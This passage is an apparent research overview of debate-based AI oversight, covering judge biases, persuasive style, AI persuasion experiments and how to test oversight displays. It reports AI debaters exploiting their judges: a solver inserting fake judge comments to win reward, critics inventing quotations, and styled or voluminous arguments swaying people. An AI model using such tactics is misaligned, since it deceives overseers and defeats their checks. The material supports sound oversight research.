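Voting works only if judges are right more often than not and make different mistakes. If each of three independent judges is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy. In the experiment, groups in which most members had the right general belief reached 86.1% accuracy with weighted voting, compared with 44.4% for groups in which most members had the wrong belief.

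Discussion made people more confident but not significantly more accurate. In one experiment, two to four people who had read the same debate discussed it in an online chat for 3 to 10 minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. In another experiment, each person exchanged short messages with two AI models that took opposite sides. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change, and confidence rose again.

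The confidence people reported after reading a debate was more useful. Of the judges who were at least 75% confident, 74.0% were right, compared with 61.3% of all judges. An organisation could accept the confident judgements and send the rest to more judges, but it would have to collect the confidence ratings before any discussion raised them.

### Why AI judges don't settle the question

Studying prior beliefs would be much cheaper with AI judges, which an experimenter can instruct to hold any view, but their results differ from people's and vary between models. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the demographic details and COVID-19 views of particular kinds of people. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without such details.

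Carro and colleagues found that beliefs a model was instructed to hold were much harder to change than people's own beliefs. People with wrong beliefs had become more accurate after debate, but when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to hold the wrong general belief, its accuracy on specific questions fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Consultancy, which had not helped those people, raised Claude's accuracy from 11.0% to 21.0%. When instructed to hold the right belief, Claude improved slightly after debate, from 91.4% to 93.4%, but fell from 92.0% to 75.0% after consultancy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to hold the wrong belief, improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate.

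The researchers told the models to answer from an assigned point of view, which isn't the same as believing it, and also to change their minds if the arguments were good enough. A model may simply have given priority to the first instruction, so the results provide little evidence of how people with real convictions would respond.

The experiments with panels of AI judges may be more useful as a warning. When three copies of Claude discussed a debate and had to agree on an answer, the share of panels with the right answer fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Even when the judges didn't have to agree, those in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. Increasing the panel from three to seven made no significant difference.

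Panels of seven judges built from different models did improve with discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). The researchers also gave these judges different demographic profiles, so it is unclear whether the models or the profiles caused the improvement. Human groups may behave differently, but pressure to agree is a plausible danger for them too.

### What the three designs can show

| Experiment | What judges brought with them | What the researchers compared | Main result |
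|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Knowledge that the AI was usually right | Questioning the AI, with or without first reading arguments for both answers | More errors caught when the AI was wrong, but no overall gain |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | The same, plus the AI's answer and explanation | Online research with or without AI guidance | No gain from guidance, and more confidence in wrong answers |
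| Rahman and colleagues | Mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 | Debate and consultancy | Debate 10 points ahead |
| Carro and colleagues | Right or wrong ideas about unfamiliar technology | Judges before and after debate or consultancy | A gain after debate and none after consultancy |

The last two experiments look more favourable to debate partly because ordinary consultancy is easier to beat than an AI that is right 75% of the time. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading AI model as the adviser. The experiments by Carro and colleagues did not test open consultancy, because their consultants defended assigned answers.

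None of the three teams tested a full debate, with rebuttals, on human judges who already knew which answer the AI favoured. In the first study, two opening arguments made such judges more sceptical. Rebuttals might strengthen that effect, or they might do nothing if judges have already decided which debater to believe.

### Setting up the judging

Before judges see any arguments, the organisers should ask them for their general view of the topic, their answer to the question and how sure they are. If judges might guess which answer the AI favours, the organisers should ask about that too. For the claim about strawberries, a judge might write that fruit is generally a good source of vitamin C, that the claim is 70% likely to be true, and that the assistant probably rated it "Accurate". Afterwards, the organisers should count both how many right answers became wrong and how many wrong answers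 became right, because large numbers of both can cancel out in a single average.

Asking judges for their views before the debate may affect their judgement, for example by making them more attached to their answer. All three teams did this, so they cannot show what difference it made. An organisation could check by leaving out the questions for some randomly chosen judges. Debaters should not see the answers, because they could use them to tailor their arguments.

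Hiding the AI's preferred answer is easiest when two copies of the same model debate. The organisers can give the copies neutral names, assign the sides at random, and remove any verdict or confidence score. Judges may still work out which side the model favours, perhaps because one debater argues less forcefully. The organisers can check for this by asking judges to guess at the end. If the judges are right much more than half the time, the debate is still revealing the model's preference.

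Hiding the AI's answer from the judge can lower average accuracy when the AI is usually right, as Agarwal and colleagues found when people judged every case. The organisation can avoid some of that loss by using the AI's answer after the judge has decided, for example by accepting answers on which the two agree and sending disagreements to a second group. Agreement is a stronger check if the judge decided without knowing the AI's answer.

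The judges should hold different views on the topic, and not just be people the recruiter finds reasonable. The organisation often doesn't know in advance which view is right, and judges who share a mistake will outvote anyone who notices it. The drawback is that where one view is clearly right, a mixed group will be less accurate than a group who all hold it. Recruiters should ask people what they think instead of relying on demographic variety, since people of different ages and backgrounds can share the same misconception.

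Each judge should record a final answer and a confidence rating before talking to the others. The organisation should then combine the answers by majority vote, and use the confidence ratings to break ties or to choose cases for further review. If judges then discuss a case, the organisation should keep their original votes, because a unanimous answer reached after discussion may reflect pressure to agree. When the votes split according to the judges' original opinions, the debate has probably not settled the question, and the organisation should look for better evidence before counting the votes.

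## Guarding against persuasive style

A debate's rules can limit how much each side writes and what it may quote, but they leave the style up to each side. A debater can make a weak case look stronger by writing at length, using technical vocabulary or repeating one striking fact. An opponent can object, but this uses up part of its word limit, and the judge still has to agree that the style is misleading. The few experiments on this problem suggest that style can sway people even when they hear both sides, and that training debaters to win makes the problem worse.

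### Detective stories with known culprits

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had people judge AI-written debates about four short detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Judges read only the debate, in which both sides presented facts, argued their case and then rebutted the other's. The debaters could interpret the story's facts but not invent any.

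In one story, a necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. The thief wore pointed heels, which leave dents in the carpet. The innocent suspect, a colonel, wore a baggy suit with large pockets.

The researchers generated one plain debate for each story, and 16 versions in which one side's argument and rebuttal used one of four styles:

- Anchoring, in which the debater keeps measuring later evidence against a fact from its opening.
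- Fallacies, such as presenting two options as the only ones.
- Jargon, in which the debater describes ordinary facts in legal or technical terms.
- Verbosity, in which the debater makes a longer case with an additional reason.

The side accusing the culprit used the style in half the styled debates, and the side accusing the innocent suspect used it in the other half. There were 68 debates in total, including four plain ones. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a $0.50 bonus if they chose the right side.

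| Side that used the style | Judges | Share who chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

On average, the styles shifted judgements by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). This is half the difference between the last two rows, and it assumes that a style helps both speakers equally. The plain debates don't fit that assumption well. Compared with them, style gained the second speaker 21 points and the first speaker nothing, although 72 judges are too few to rule out a benefit to the first speaker.

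No single style had a significant effect. The estimates were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies, each based on only 72 to 76 judges who saw that style. The differences between the styles could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't show which style a rule should target first.

Judges identified the culprit in just over half of the debates, whether the arguments were plain or styled. The styles helped the right side as often as the wrong one, so average accuracy did not fall. A debater that used them only when arguing for wrong answers would lower accuracy. Judges who are close to guessing may also be easier to sway than judges who have quotations they can trust, as they did in the 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues.

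#### Debates that had already swayed an AI judge

Liu and colleagues had six AI models judge each styled debate and compared each model's choice with the one it made in the plain debate. They kept the styled debate only if at least one model moved towards the styled side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated another version.

The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of text that had already worked on an AI judge, and ordinary jargon or long-windedness may have less effect. The screening may also have selected for differences other than style, such as a clearer explanation of a clue. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to screen plain rewrites the same way. The verbose debates raise a similar doubt, because their extra reason was real, and a judge who gave it some weight was not necessarily making a mistake.

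However, training a debater against an AI judge also reinforces whatever sways that judge. The study suggests that the resulting text can sway people too.

A more serious limitation is that the opponent could not respond to the style, because the researchers rewrote only the styled side's turns. A real opponent could explain that a technical term describes something ordinary, or name a third option that the other side had left out. The study shows that hearing two sides does not by itself protect judges from style, but it did not test how well an opponent who is free to object would protect them.

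#### What judges noticed

After choosing a side, the judges said whether they had noticed any biased argument. Of those who read a styled debate, 55.2% said yes, but so did 48.6% of those who read a plain one. Only 29.6% identified the side that used the style, and 11.1% identified the style as well.

Judges who identified the styled side were less likely to have chosen it (48%, compared with 63% of the other judges, p = 0.014). They identified it after making their choice, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. They were no more accurate than the other judges. The styled side was right half the time, so a judge who rejects cases for their style will reject many correct ones.

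Judges followed a style equally often whether or not they were familiar with it. High confidence did not indicate accuracy, since judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. But confident judges were more accurate than the rest in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, so an organisation should check whether confidence predicts accuracy on its own task before it accepts confident verdicts.

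Judges were also more accurate when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63%, compared with 41%). Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker, but the speaking order never changed within a story, and the culprit's accuser spoke first in the two stories judges found easiest. With only four stories, the effect of speaking order can't be separated from the effect of story difficulty.

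### One persuader and no opponent

There is much stronger evidence on how persuasive AI is when no opponent argues against it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted about something non-political.

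The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved people by 4.6 points more. The debaters then practised for another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

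In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the experiments, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how much people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. People could hardly tell when a persuader was inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether they thought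 their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05).

#### What this means for a debate

These results suggest that a judge cannot be the main safeguard against false claims. An opponent or a quotation check has to catch them. The results also support a word limit, although a limit only reduces persuasion. The slowed-down AI matched the coached debaters, who still moved people by 9.7 points.

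But the experiments do not show that AI debaters would lead judges to wrong answers. They measured changes in opinion on policy questions, most of which have no agreed answer, and nobody presented the other side. In a debate between two copies of the same model, both sides are equally skilled, so some of their persuasive power may cancel out. The result then depends on whether the right answer is easier to argue for. In the 2024 debates it was, and its advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive.

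Rahman and colleagues came closer to testing whether an opponent protects the judge. They compared debate with consultancy and found that mainstream judges abandoned far fewer right answers in debates than in consultancies. But they did not vary style, so their experiment shows only that an opponent helps against a misleading case in general.

Persuasion also fades over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That fading doesn't help much in a debate, because the judge gives a verdict straight away.

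### What training rewards

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by selecting the best of several drafts. Training goes further by making the model more likely to repeat whatever won. If a judge slightly prefers long answers, a debater gets the same reward for winning with a longer answer as for winning with better evidence. Over many rounds, it can learn to win reliably by exploiting even a small preference.

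Reward hacking is earning a high reward without doing the intended task well. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) argues that reward hacking is a structural problem when a model trains on its own judgements of answers, with no correct answers for comparison.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent can prevent it. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. In this study from August 2026, the Google DeepMind team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed the same throughout. Each debate had four steps:

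1. The model writes a solution.
2. A critic, which is the same model with different instructions, argues that the solution is wrong.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share.

The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained one model with the same judge but no critic, and another that was rewarded for matching the correct answers.

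| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Training with a critic closed 2.1 of the 4.7 points (45%) between the first and last rows. This gain is small, but the critic mattered more after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The model learned to include fake comments from the judge or critic, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. On a task with no answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that keeps the model accurate even if they train for too long.

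#### Keeping the critic under control

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. The researchers then penalised criticisms that exceeded a limit, and limits of up to 150 words kept the two sides balanced. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit current AI judges unless the rules restrict them.

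Even with a limit, the critic did not become honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for defeating them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing most of its reasoning, the critic often invented quotations or errors. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, although the solver's replies relied partly on capital letters and accusations.

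In one variant, the judge compared two separate solutions with no critic, and the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution. A critic seems to help only if it trains alongside the solver, since critics that did not train gave no improvement.

No human judged these debates. People may not fall for fake comments from a judge, but they have weaknesses that an AI judge lacks. The problems also had definite answers that the judge could sometimes work out for itself, which is rarely possible with a disputed policy or a complicated plan. The study is good evidence that an opponent can slow reward hacking, but it does not measure how well people would resist a debater trained to persuade them.

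### Possible defences

#### Varied juries

Voting can amplify a mistake that most judges share. Suppose each of nine judges is right 55% of the time, and a style used by the wrong side lowers this by 8.6 points, to 46.4%. The majority's accuracy then falls by 21 points, from about 62% to 41%.

A varied jury helps only if its members are swayed by different styles, and the evidence on people is discouraging. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI was significantly more persuasive than human persuaders in 45 of 49 groups defined by characteristics such as age, politics and personality. Its advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0), which is a modest reason to recruit knowledgeable judges.

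*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) claims that a jury of different AI models reading anonymous transcripts resists position bias and models' preference for their own answers. Nobody has shown that the same design protects human judges from persuasive style. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists how to weight different judges' responses as an open problem.

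#### Cases that survive some wrong judgements

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a theoretical proposal from the same institute, allows for mistakes that judges share. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε (epsilon), and that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may choose a fraction ε of all the questions a judge could face and replace the judge's answers to them, and Alice wins only if her case still holds.

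Suppose a case depends on 100 small judgements, all equally likely to come up, and Bob may overturn five. The case survives if it needs 60 favourable judgements and has 90, but fails if it needs all 100. So a debater can't win by finding the one question on which an impressive phrase misleads everyone.

It is difficult to decide which questions to count. People might be wrong on only 1% of everyday questions, but trained debaters could steer most debates into that 1%. Choosing ε is also hard when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion is to have larger teams with more expertise and time check some of the judgements. The proposal also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

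Researchers at the institute have since treated human supervision as a central part of the problem, as Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues do in *AI alignment is a human problem*. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (June 2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata call for solutions to the problem of debaters exploiting their judge. Liu and colleagues cite that paper when discussing the benefits and weaknesses of juries.

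#### Attention to inconsistencies

In the detective study, eight judges of styled debates said a contradiction was their main reason for choosing a side. Only two of them chose the styled side, compared with 119 of the 188 other judges who explained their choice. The sample of eight is very small, and all of them had read the same story, which was the easiest.

Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. For the stolen necklace, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who did not. But most of the judges who relied on physical evidence had one of the two easier stories, and they chose the styled side as often as other judges did. One judge chose the longer case, which blamed the colonel, and called it "more persuasive" because the colonel had large pockets.

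Liu and colleagues suggest a checklist that asks judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies before they decide. They cite courtroom research in which similar methods made decisions more consistent between judges. More consistent decisions are not necessarily more accurate, and nobody has tested such a checklist on these debates. Trying it would take little effort, and an earlier experiment found that people were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself.

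#### Limits on style

Word limits have the best support, since they removed the AI's advantage over expert debaters and stopped the mathematics critic from dominating. They do nothing about jargon or bad reasoning, and a very tight limit may leave an honest debater without room to explain a term or point out a flaw. Organisers could also try measures that none of these experiments tested. They could require debaters to define technical terms in plain words, and give each side a few extra words to object to the other's reasoning. They could also have a separate model rewrite both cases in the same plain style, though it might drop a qualification that one case depends on.

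#### Training the judges

Every judge in the detective study completed a practice debate with feedback, and style still swayed them. Familiarity with a style didn't protect them either, so giving judges a list of rhetorical tricks is unlikely to be enough. They probably need many practice debates with known answers, in which the correct side uses the suspect style as often as the incorrect side. Otherwise they may learn to distrust the style instead of ignoring it.

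Some evidence for this approach comes from AI judges. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes an improved version of the 2018 experiment in which debaters revealed parts of an image. When the judge stayed the same, more capable consultants made it less accurate, while debate kept its accuracy steady. When the judge trained on the arguments it faced, consultancy worked about as well as debate. Human judges may also need new practice debates whenever the debaters change, because a model can learn a new way to persuade them after the judges' training ends.

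## Testing a presentation before relying on it

A display that helped people check Gemini's sentences may not help other judges with other questions, so an organisation that wants to use it needs to run its own trial. The trial has to show whether judges decide better with the display than without it, and whether a cheaper method would work as well.

### Collecting questions with known answers

The organisers start with questions like those the judges will face in practice, and someone other than the AI has to establish the answers. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues had specialists verify the answers. The researchers also reworded questions taken from existing materials so that participants could not find the answers by searching for the exact text.

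A few wrong answers in the answer key can badly distort a test's results. Suppose an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 two-option questions, and the key is wrong on 2% of them at random. The AI will then seem to have made 68 mistakes, although it was right on 19 of those questions. Judges who sensibly agreed with it on those 19 will seem to have relied on it too much. A second specialist should recheck the questions where the AI's answer differs from the key, and also a sample where the two match, because otherwise every correction will favour the AI.

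People often most need help supervising an AI on questions that are too hard even for experts, but nobody can test a display directly on those questions. Organisers usually test it instead on questions that specialists can answer and the judges can't. They can also use problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to confirm, such as a program with a planted bug, or predictions that will be settled within a few months.

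With any of these, the organisers can sort the questions by how often unaided judges get them wrong, then check whether the display helps as much on the hardest questions as on the easiest. Recchia and colleagues call for more tests of this kind. If the benefit shrinks as questions get harder, there is little reason to expect it on questions that are harder still. If the benefit holds steady, that is some evidence that the display would help on harder questions too, but it doesn't prove it.

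### Choosing the comparisons

Each comparison rules out a different explanation for a good result.

| Comparison | What the judge gets | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted judges | The question, with the same time and web access | Judges would have done as well without the display |
| Accepting the AI's answer | No judge takes part | The judges add nothing to the AI |
| Consultancy | One adviser defending an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time | One-sided advice from a possibly misleading adviser would have worked as well |
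| Open consultancy | The AI's own answer and its case for it | Asking the AI directly and reading its reasons would have worked as well |
| Evidence only | The same quotations, with no arguments or verdict | The quotations did all the work |

To find out how accurate judges would be if they simply accepted the AI's answers, the organisers only have to compare those answers with the key. Judges often find it hard to do better than this. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

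Many experiments compare debate with ordinary consultancy, which is easy to beat because the adviser is wrong half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating it doesn't help anyone choose between debate and other serious methods.

Open consultancy is a harder test. Recchia and colleagues trace the term to Roger (2024), who argued that the adviser should also be trained to make its chosen answer as convincing as possible. Their adviser had no such training, but they still could not reliably outperform it.

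But open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to argue for, has its own weakness. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate it with the extreme case of a judge who always believes the AI. On a sample of school mathematics problems, they found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would score very well while providing no supervision. A trial that measures only accuracy with a mostly honest model would make this arrangement look like a good choice.

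An organisation deciding how to use the model it has should therefore include open consultancy in its tests. If it is worried that a model might deceive it, it should also test ordinary consultancy, which shows how judges respond when the adviser argues for a wrong answer.

### Measuring whether truthful arguing pays

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on how often the AI happens to be honest. They run the procedure twice on each question, once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one, and compare how far the judge believes it each time:

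agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the AI has argued for it. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29, so the AI does better by arguing for the true answer. The two probabilities come from separate runs and need not add up to 1. A judge who believes everything gives a probability of 1 both times, so the difference is zero.

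When identical models debate and write simultaneously, both runs produce the same transcript, so the measure is equivalent to the judge's accuracy. In consultancy, the two can differ greatly.

The measure was tested on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as the agents. The scores come from a version based on squared errors, which can't exceed 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, compared with 1.24 for the judge working alone and 1.23 for a single one-sided argument. Consultancy, in which the judge could also ask questions, scored only 0.28 to 0.37. Questioning the adviser seems to have made this judge easier to mislead.

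Debate therefore had only a small lead over giving the judge no help, and a larger one over consultancy. The experiment had no human judges, and it assumes that a model told to defend a wrong answer argues as a deceptive model would. The measure is also an average, so a good score is possible even if lying works very well on a few questions. The measure is still worth computing in a trial with people, by having the AI defend the right answer for half the judges of each question and the wrong answer for the rest.

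### Deciding how many judgements to collect

Suppose the organisers hope to detect a rise in accuracy from 67% to 73%, about the difference that quotations made for the less practised judges in the Google DeepMind study. They want an 80% chance of getting a significant result (p < 0.05) if the rise is real. With *a* and *b* as the two accuracies, the number of independent judgements needed in each group is approximately:

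*n* = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

= 7.85 × (0.67 × 0.33 + 0.73 × 0.27) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 910

The number of judgements needed depends heavily on the size of the difference. One figure caption in the paper by Jain and colleagues gives unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, not 67.3%. If 69.3% is right, detecting a rise to 73.3% would take about 2,000 judgements per group.

Judgements by the same person aren't independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each judge rates *m* questions, the organisers should multiply the number of judgements needed by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. With 36 questions each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.75, so each group needs about 2,500 judgements from 70 people. Having more judges answer fewer questions each would reduce the number of judgements needed.

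By a rough calculation, each group in the Jain study made about 1,200 judgements on the 280 uncertain sentences, with each person making 16 or 17. At the same correlation, these would give as much information as about 670 independent judgements. Although the experiment was fairly large, it was probably still too small to detect a 6-point difference reliably, which is another reason to treat its averages with caution.

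A test needs enough questions as well as enough judges, because organisers who collect a thousand judgements of four questions learn mostly about those four. The statistical model should allow for differences between questions and between judges. Recchia and colleagues fitted such models in their first study, but some failed to produce a usable result, so they also reported simpler versions.

Before collecting data, the organisers should write down the main comparison, the analysis and the rules for excluding judges. Recchia and colleagues tested eight hypotheses in their first study but registered only three for the second, partly to reduce the risk of false positives.

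### Running the trial

The organisers randomly assign each judge to only one display and run all the groups at the same time. Jain and colleagues repeated their unassisted condition alongside the nine displays because accuracy may vary with the time of day or week and with practice.

For each question, the judge gives a first answer and a confidence rating, sees the display, and gives a final answer and rating. Software records the time spent and which sources the judge opened. Answering first may make judges more careful, so some randomly chosen judges should see the display straight away.

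### Measuring how judges respond to right and wrong advice

The first answer matters because a judge who ends up agreeing with the AI may have agreed with it from the start. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave those cases out and define two measures:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that received right advice

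relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that received wrong advice

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both range from 0 to 100%, and a perfect judge would score 100% on each. Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced it, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without the highlighting and 69.5% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so a trial that measured only accuracy would have missed the change in reliance.

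The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people given explanations with examples were more likely to accept right advice than people given explanations without examples, but less likely to resist wrong advice than people given no explanation.

#### An invented trial

All the figures in this trial are invented. Judges make 200 judgements with display A, which gives the AI's verdict and reasoning, and 200 with display B, which gives only search results and quotations. Judges using display B don't see the AI's verdict, but it still counts as the advice. To keep the example simple, both sets of judgements start with the same pattern of first answers.

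| Judge's first answer | AI's verdict | Judgements per display | Right at the end with A | Right at the end with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90 | 88 | 86 |
| Wrong | Right | 50 | 40 | 27 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 12 | 24 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | | 200 | 142 | 142 |

Final accuracy is 142 ÷ 200, or 71%, with both displays, up from 60% for the first answers. Relative AI reliance (second row) is 40 ÷ 50 = 80% for A and 27 ÷ 50 = 54% for B. Relative self-reliance (third row) is 12 ÷ 30 = 40% for A and 24 ÷ 30 = 80% for B. With display A, judges correct more of their mistakes, but they also abandon most of the right answers that the AI disputes.

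The judges also rated their confidence. With display A, they were 90% sure of 150 answers, of which 108 (72%) were right, and 60% sure of the other 50, of which 34 (68%) were right. With B, they were 90% sure of 80 answers, of which 70 (88%) were right, and 60% sure of the other 120, of which 72 (60%) were right. The judges' confidence therefore helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones with B, but barely does with A. The Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.23 for A and 0.19 for B.

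Brier scores can mislead in the same way as accuracy, because judges can score well by trusting an AI that is usually right. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people who had not read the two opposing arguments had better Brier scores than those who had (p = 0.006). The researchers attribute this to the first group's greater trust in a mostly accurate model.

Relative self-reliance is based on only 30 judgements per display here, so if the measured figure is 40%, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 58%. Telling 60% from 70% would take about 350 such judgements per display, or about 2,350 judgements of all kinds per display if 15% of them are usable for this measure. Schemmer and colleagues got more usable judgements by choosing reviews so that an AI with 86% accuracy was right on only half. Results from this method have to be reweighted to the AI's normal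 accuracy, and judges who notice so many mistakes may trust the AI less than they would in practice.

### Adding time and cost

Suppose judges in the invented trial earn $18 an hour and take two minutes per question with display A and four with B. Each judgement then costs $0.60 with A and $1.20 with B. At 71% accuracy, each correct judgement costs $0.85 with A and $1.69 with B.

That calculation leaves out the free alternative of accepting the AI's own verdicts, which are right on 140 of the 200 questions. Either display adds only two correct answers, at $60 each with A and $120 each with B. If the purpose is to catch the AI's mistakes, the displays cost about the same per mistake caught. Judges catch 14 of the AI's 60 mistakes with A, at $8.57 each, and 29 with B, at $8.28 each. But they also reject 12 of its right answers with A and 27 with B, and someone has to deal with those.

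Real trials can have equally poor returns. In the first wave of their second study, Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 per question, or about $24 per correct judgement, and the judgements were no more accurate than GPT-4's own.

A longer review isn't always safer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a procedure in which a person accepts a claim only if it passes a series of small checks. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but also gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. If a judge carries out each check correctly 95% of the time and any slip leads to rejection, a true claim survives five checks about 77% of the time and ten about 60%. The 95% is an invented figure, and the paper's simulations used no people, so a trial has to measure how often judges slip and whether they slip more as they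 tire.

### Acting on the results

A display can mislead people and still raise their average performance, because if an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise that average. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so there was no sign that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

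Asking judges whether they trust the display won't show whether it misleads them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust in the AI followed it more often (a correlation of 0.43), and people who used the evidence more reported less trust.

These signs call for a change even when average accuracy has gone up:

| Warning sign | Decision |
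|---|---|
| Judges do worse than unassisted judges on questions the AI got wrong. | Remove the verdict and reasoning, and test the quotations alone. |
| Judges accept more right advice but also more wrong advice. | Don't count the higher average as better judgement. Keep the display only if it beats accepting the AI's answer and missed errors do little harm. |
| Judges do no better than the AI alone. | Accept the AI's answer where it is reliable, and test the judges only on cases where it is unsure. |
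| Quotations alone work as well as the full display. | Drop the arguments. |
| Confidence rises but accuracy doesn't. | Don't use judges' confidence to decide which cases need a second look. |
| Judges answer much faster and rarely open the sources. | Check their accuracy on the AI's mistakes before counting the time as saved. |
| Verdicts change when someone rewrites one side in plainer language. | Tighten the rules on style, which moved judgements by 8.6 points in the detective-story experiment, and repeat the trial. |

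If none of these signs appears but the result is too uncertain to distinguish a useful gain from none, the organisers should collect more judgements or keep the cheaper method.

### Retesting

In the Google DeepMind study, quotations stopped helping the judges once they had more practice. The organisers should therefore compare assisted and unassisted judges again as their own staff gain experience.

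A new model can also change which of two displays works better, as the 74% threshold calculated earlier suggests. In the invented trial, A and B tie because the AI is right 70% of the time. If a new model were right 80% of the time and judges responded to it the same way, they would be 77.8% accurate with A and 74.2% with B. At 60%, they would be 64.2% accurate with A and 67.8% with B. Judges may also respond differently to a new model, since it may make its wrong answers more convincing.

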